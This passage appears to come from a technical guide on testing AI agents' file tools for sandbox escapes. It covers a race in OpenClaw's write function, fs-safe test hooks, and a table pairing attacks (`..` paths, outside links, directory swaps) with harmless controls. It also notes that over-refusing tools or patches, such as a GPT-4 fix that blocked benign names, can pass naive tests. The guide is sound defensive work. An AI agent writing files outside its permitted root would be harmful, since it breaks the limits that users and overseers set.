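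An error alone doesn't show that a tool left outside files unchanged. *PT-2026-25136 · Npm · Openclaw* (Positive Technologies, 2026) describes a race in OpenClaw's write function that could create or empty a file outside the root before the final check ran. A test that checked only for an error could have passed even if the outside file had been emptied. The flaw affected versions up to 2026.2.26. The repaired function opens an existing file without emptying it and checks what it has opened before truncating anything. It creates a missing file only if the name is free, and removes the file if it detects that a race put it outside the root.

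fs-safe includes hooks for forcing races, which work only when the `NODE_ENV` environment variable is set to `test`. This restriction keeps them out of normal use, so a live agent should not run with that setting.

The library's `replaceFileAtomic` function can run a callback just before the rename, so a test can kill the process at that point and then inspect the target. It also accepts a substitute file system, which can imitate a full disk or a failed rename. Killing the process doesn't imitate a power cut, so testing durability requires a virtual machine that the tester can power off abruptly, or a crash simulator like Pillai and colleagues'.

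Hooks test only the gaps where a developer thought to put one. A JavaScript hook also can't pause a compiled helper halfway through its work, so the helper needs its own hooks.

### Harmless control cases

A tool that refuses every request would pass most of the security cases in the table. It would fail the ordinary operations in the first row, but each attack also needs a control that differs from it as little as possible.

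Akhoundali and colleagues' check on their own patches shows why. They had GPT-4 write a fix for each vulnerable project, and their system accepted it only if the attacks failed and the server's home page returned the same status code as before. The fix refused any address that contained two consecutive dots, which also blocks a harmless file called `1.0..2.0`. The home page test could not detect this problem because a request for the home page contains no dots.

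Closer controls for a file tool would be:

| Attack | Control |
|---|---|
| A path with a `..` component | A file name that contains two dots |
| A link that leads outside | A link that stays inside, if the policy allows links |
| A new file through an outside link | A new file in a linked directory inside the root, under the same policy |
| A hook that swaps a directory | The same hook, changing nothing |
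| An archive with a link and a file beneath it | The same archive with an ordinary directory in place of the link |

CodeAnt used the fourth kind of control when it repeated its Claude Code edit without the swap. If the attack and its control both fail, the tool may be refusing for a reason unrelated to the attack.

The whole set should run on each operating system that the agent supports, and both with and without any native helper.
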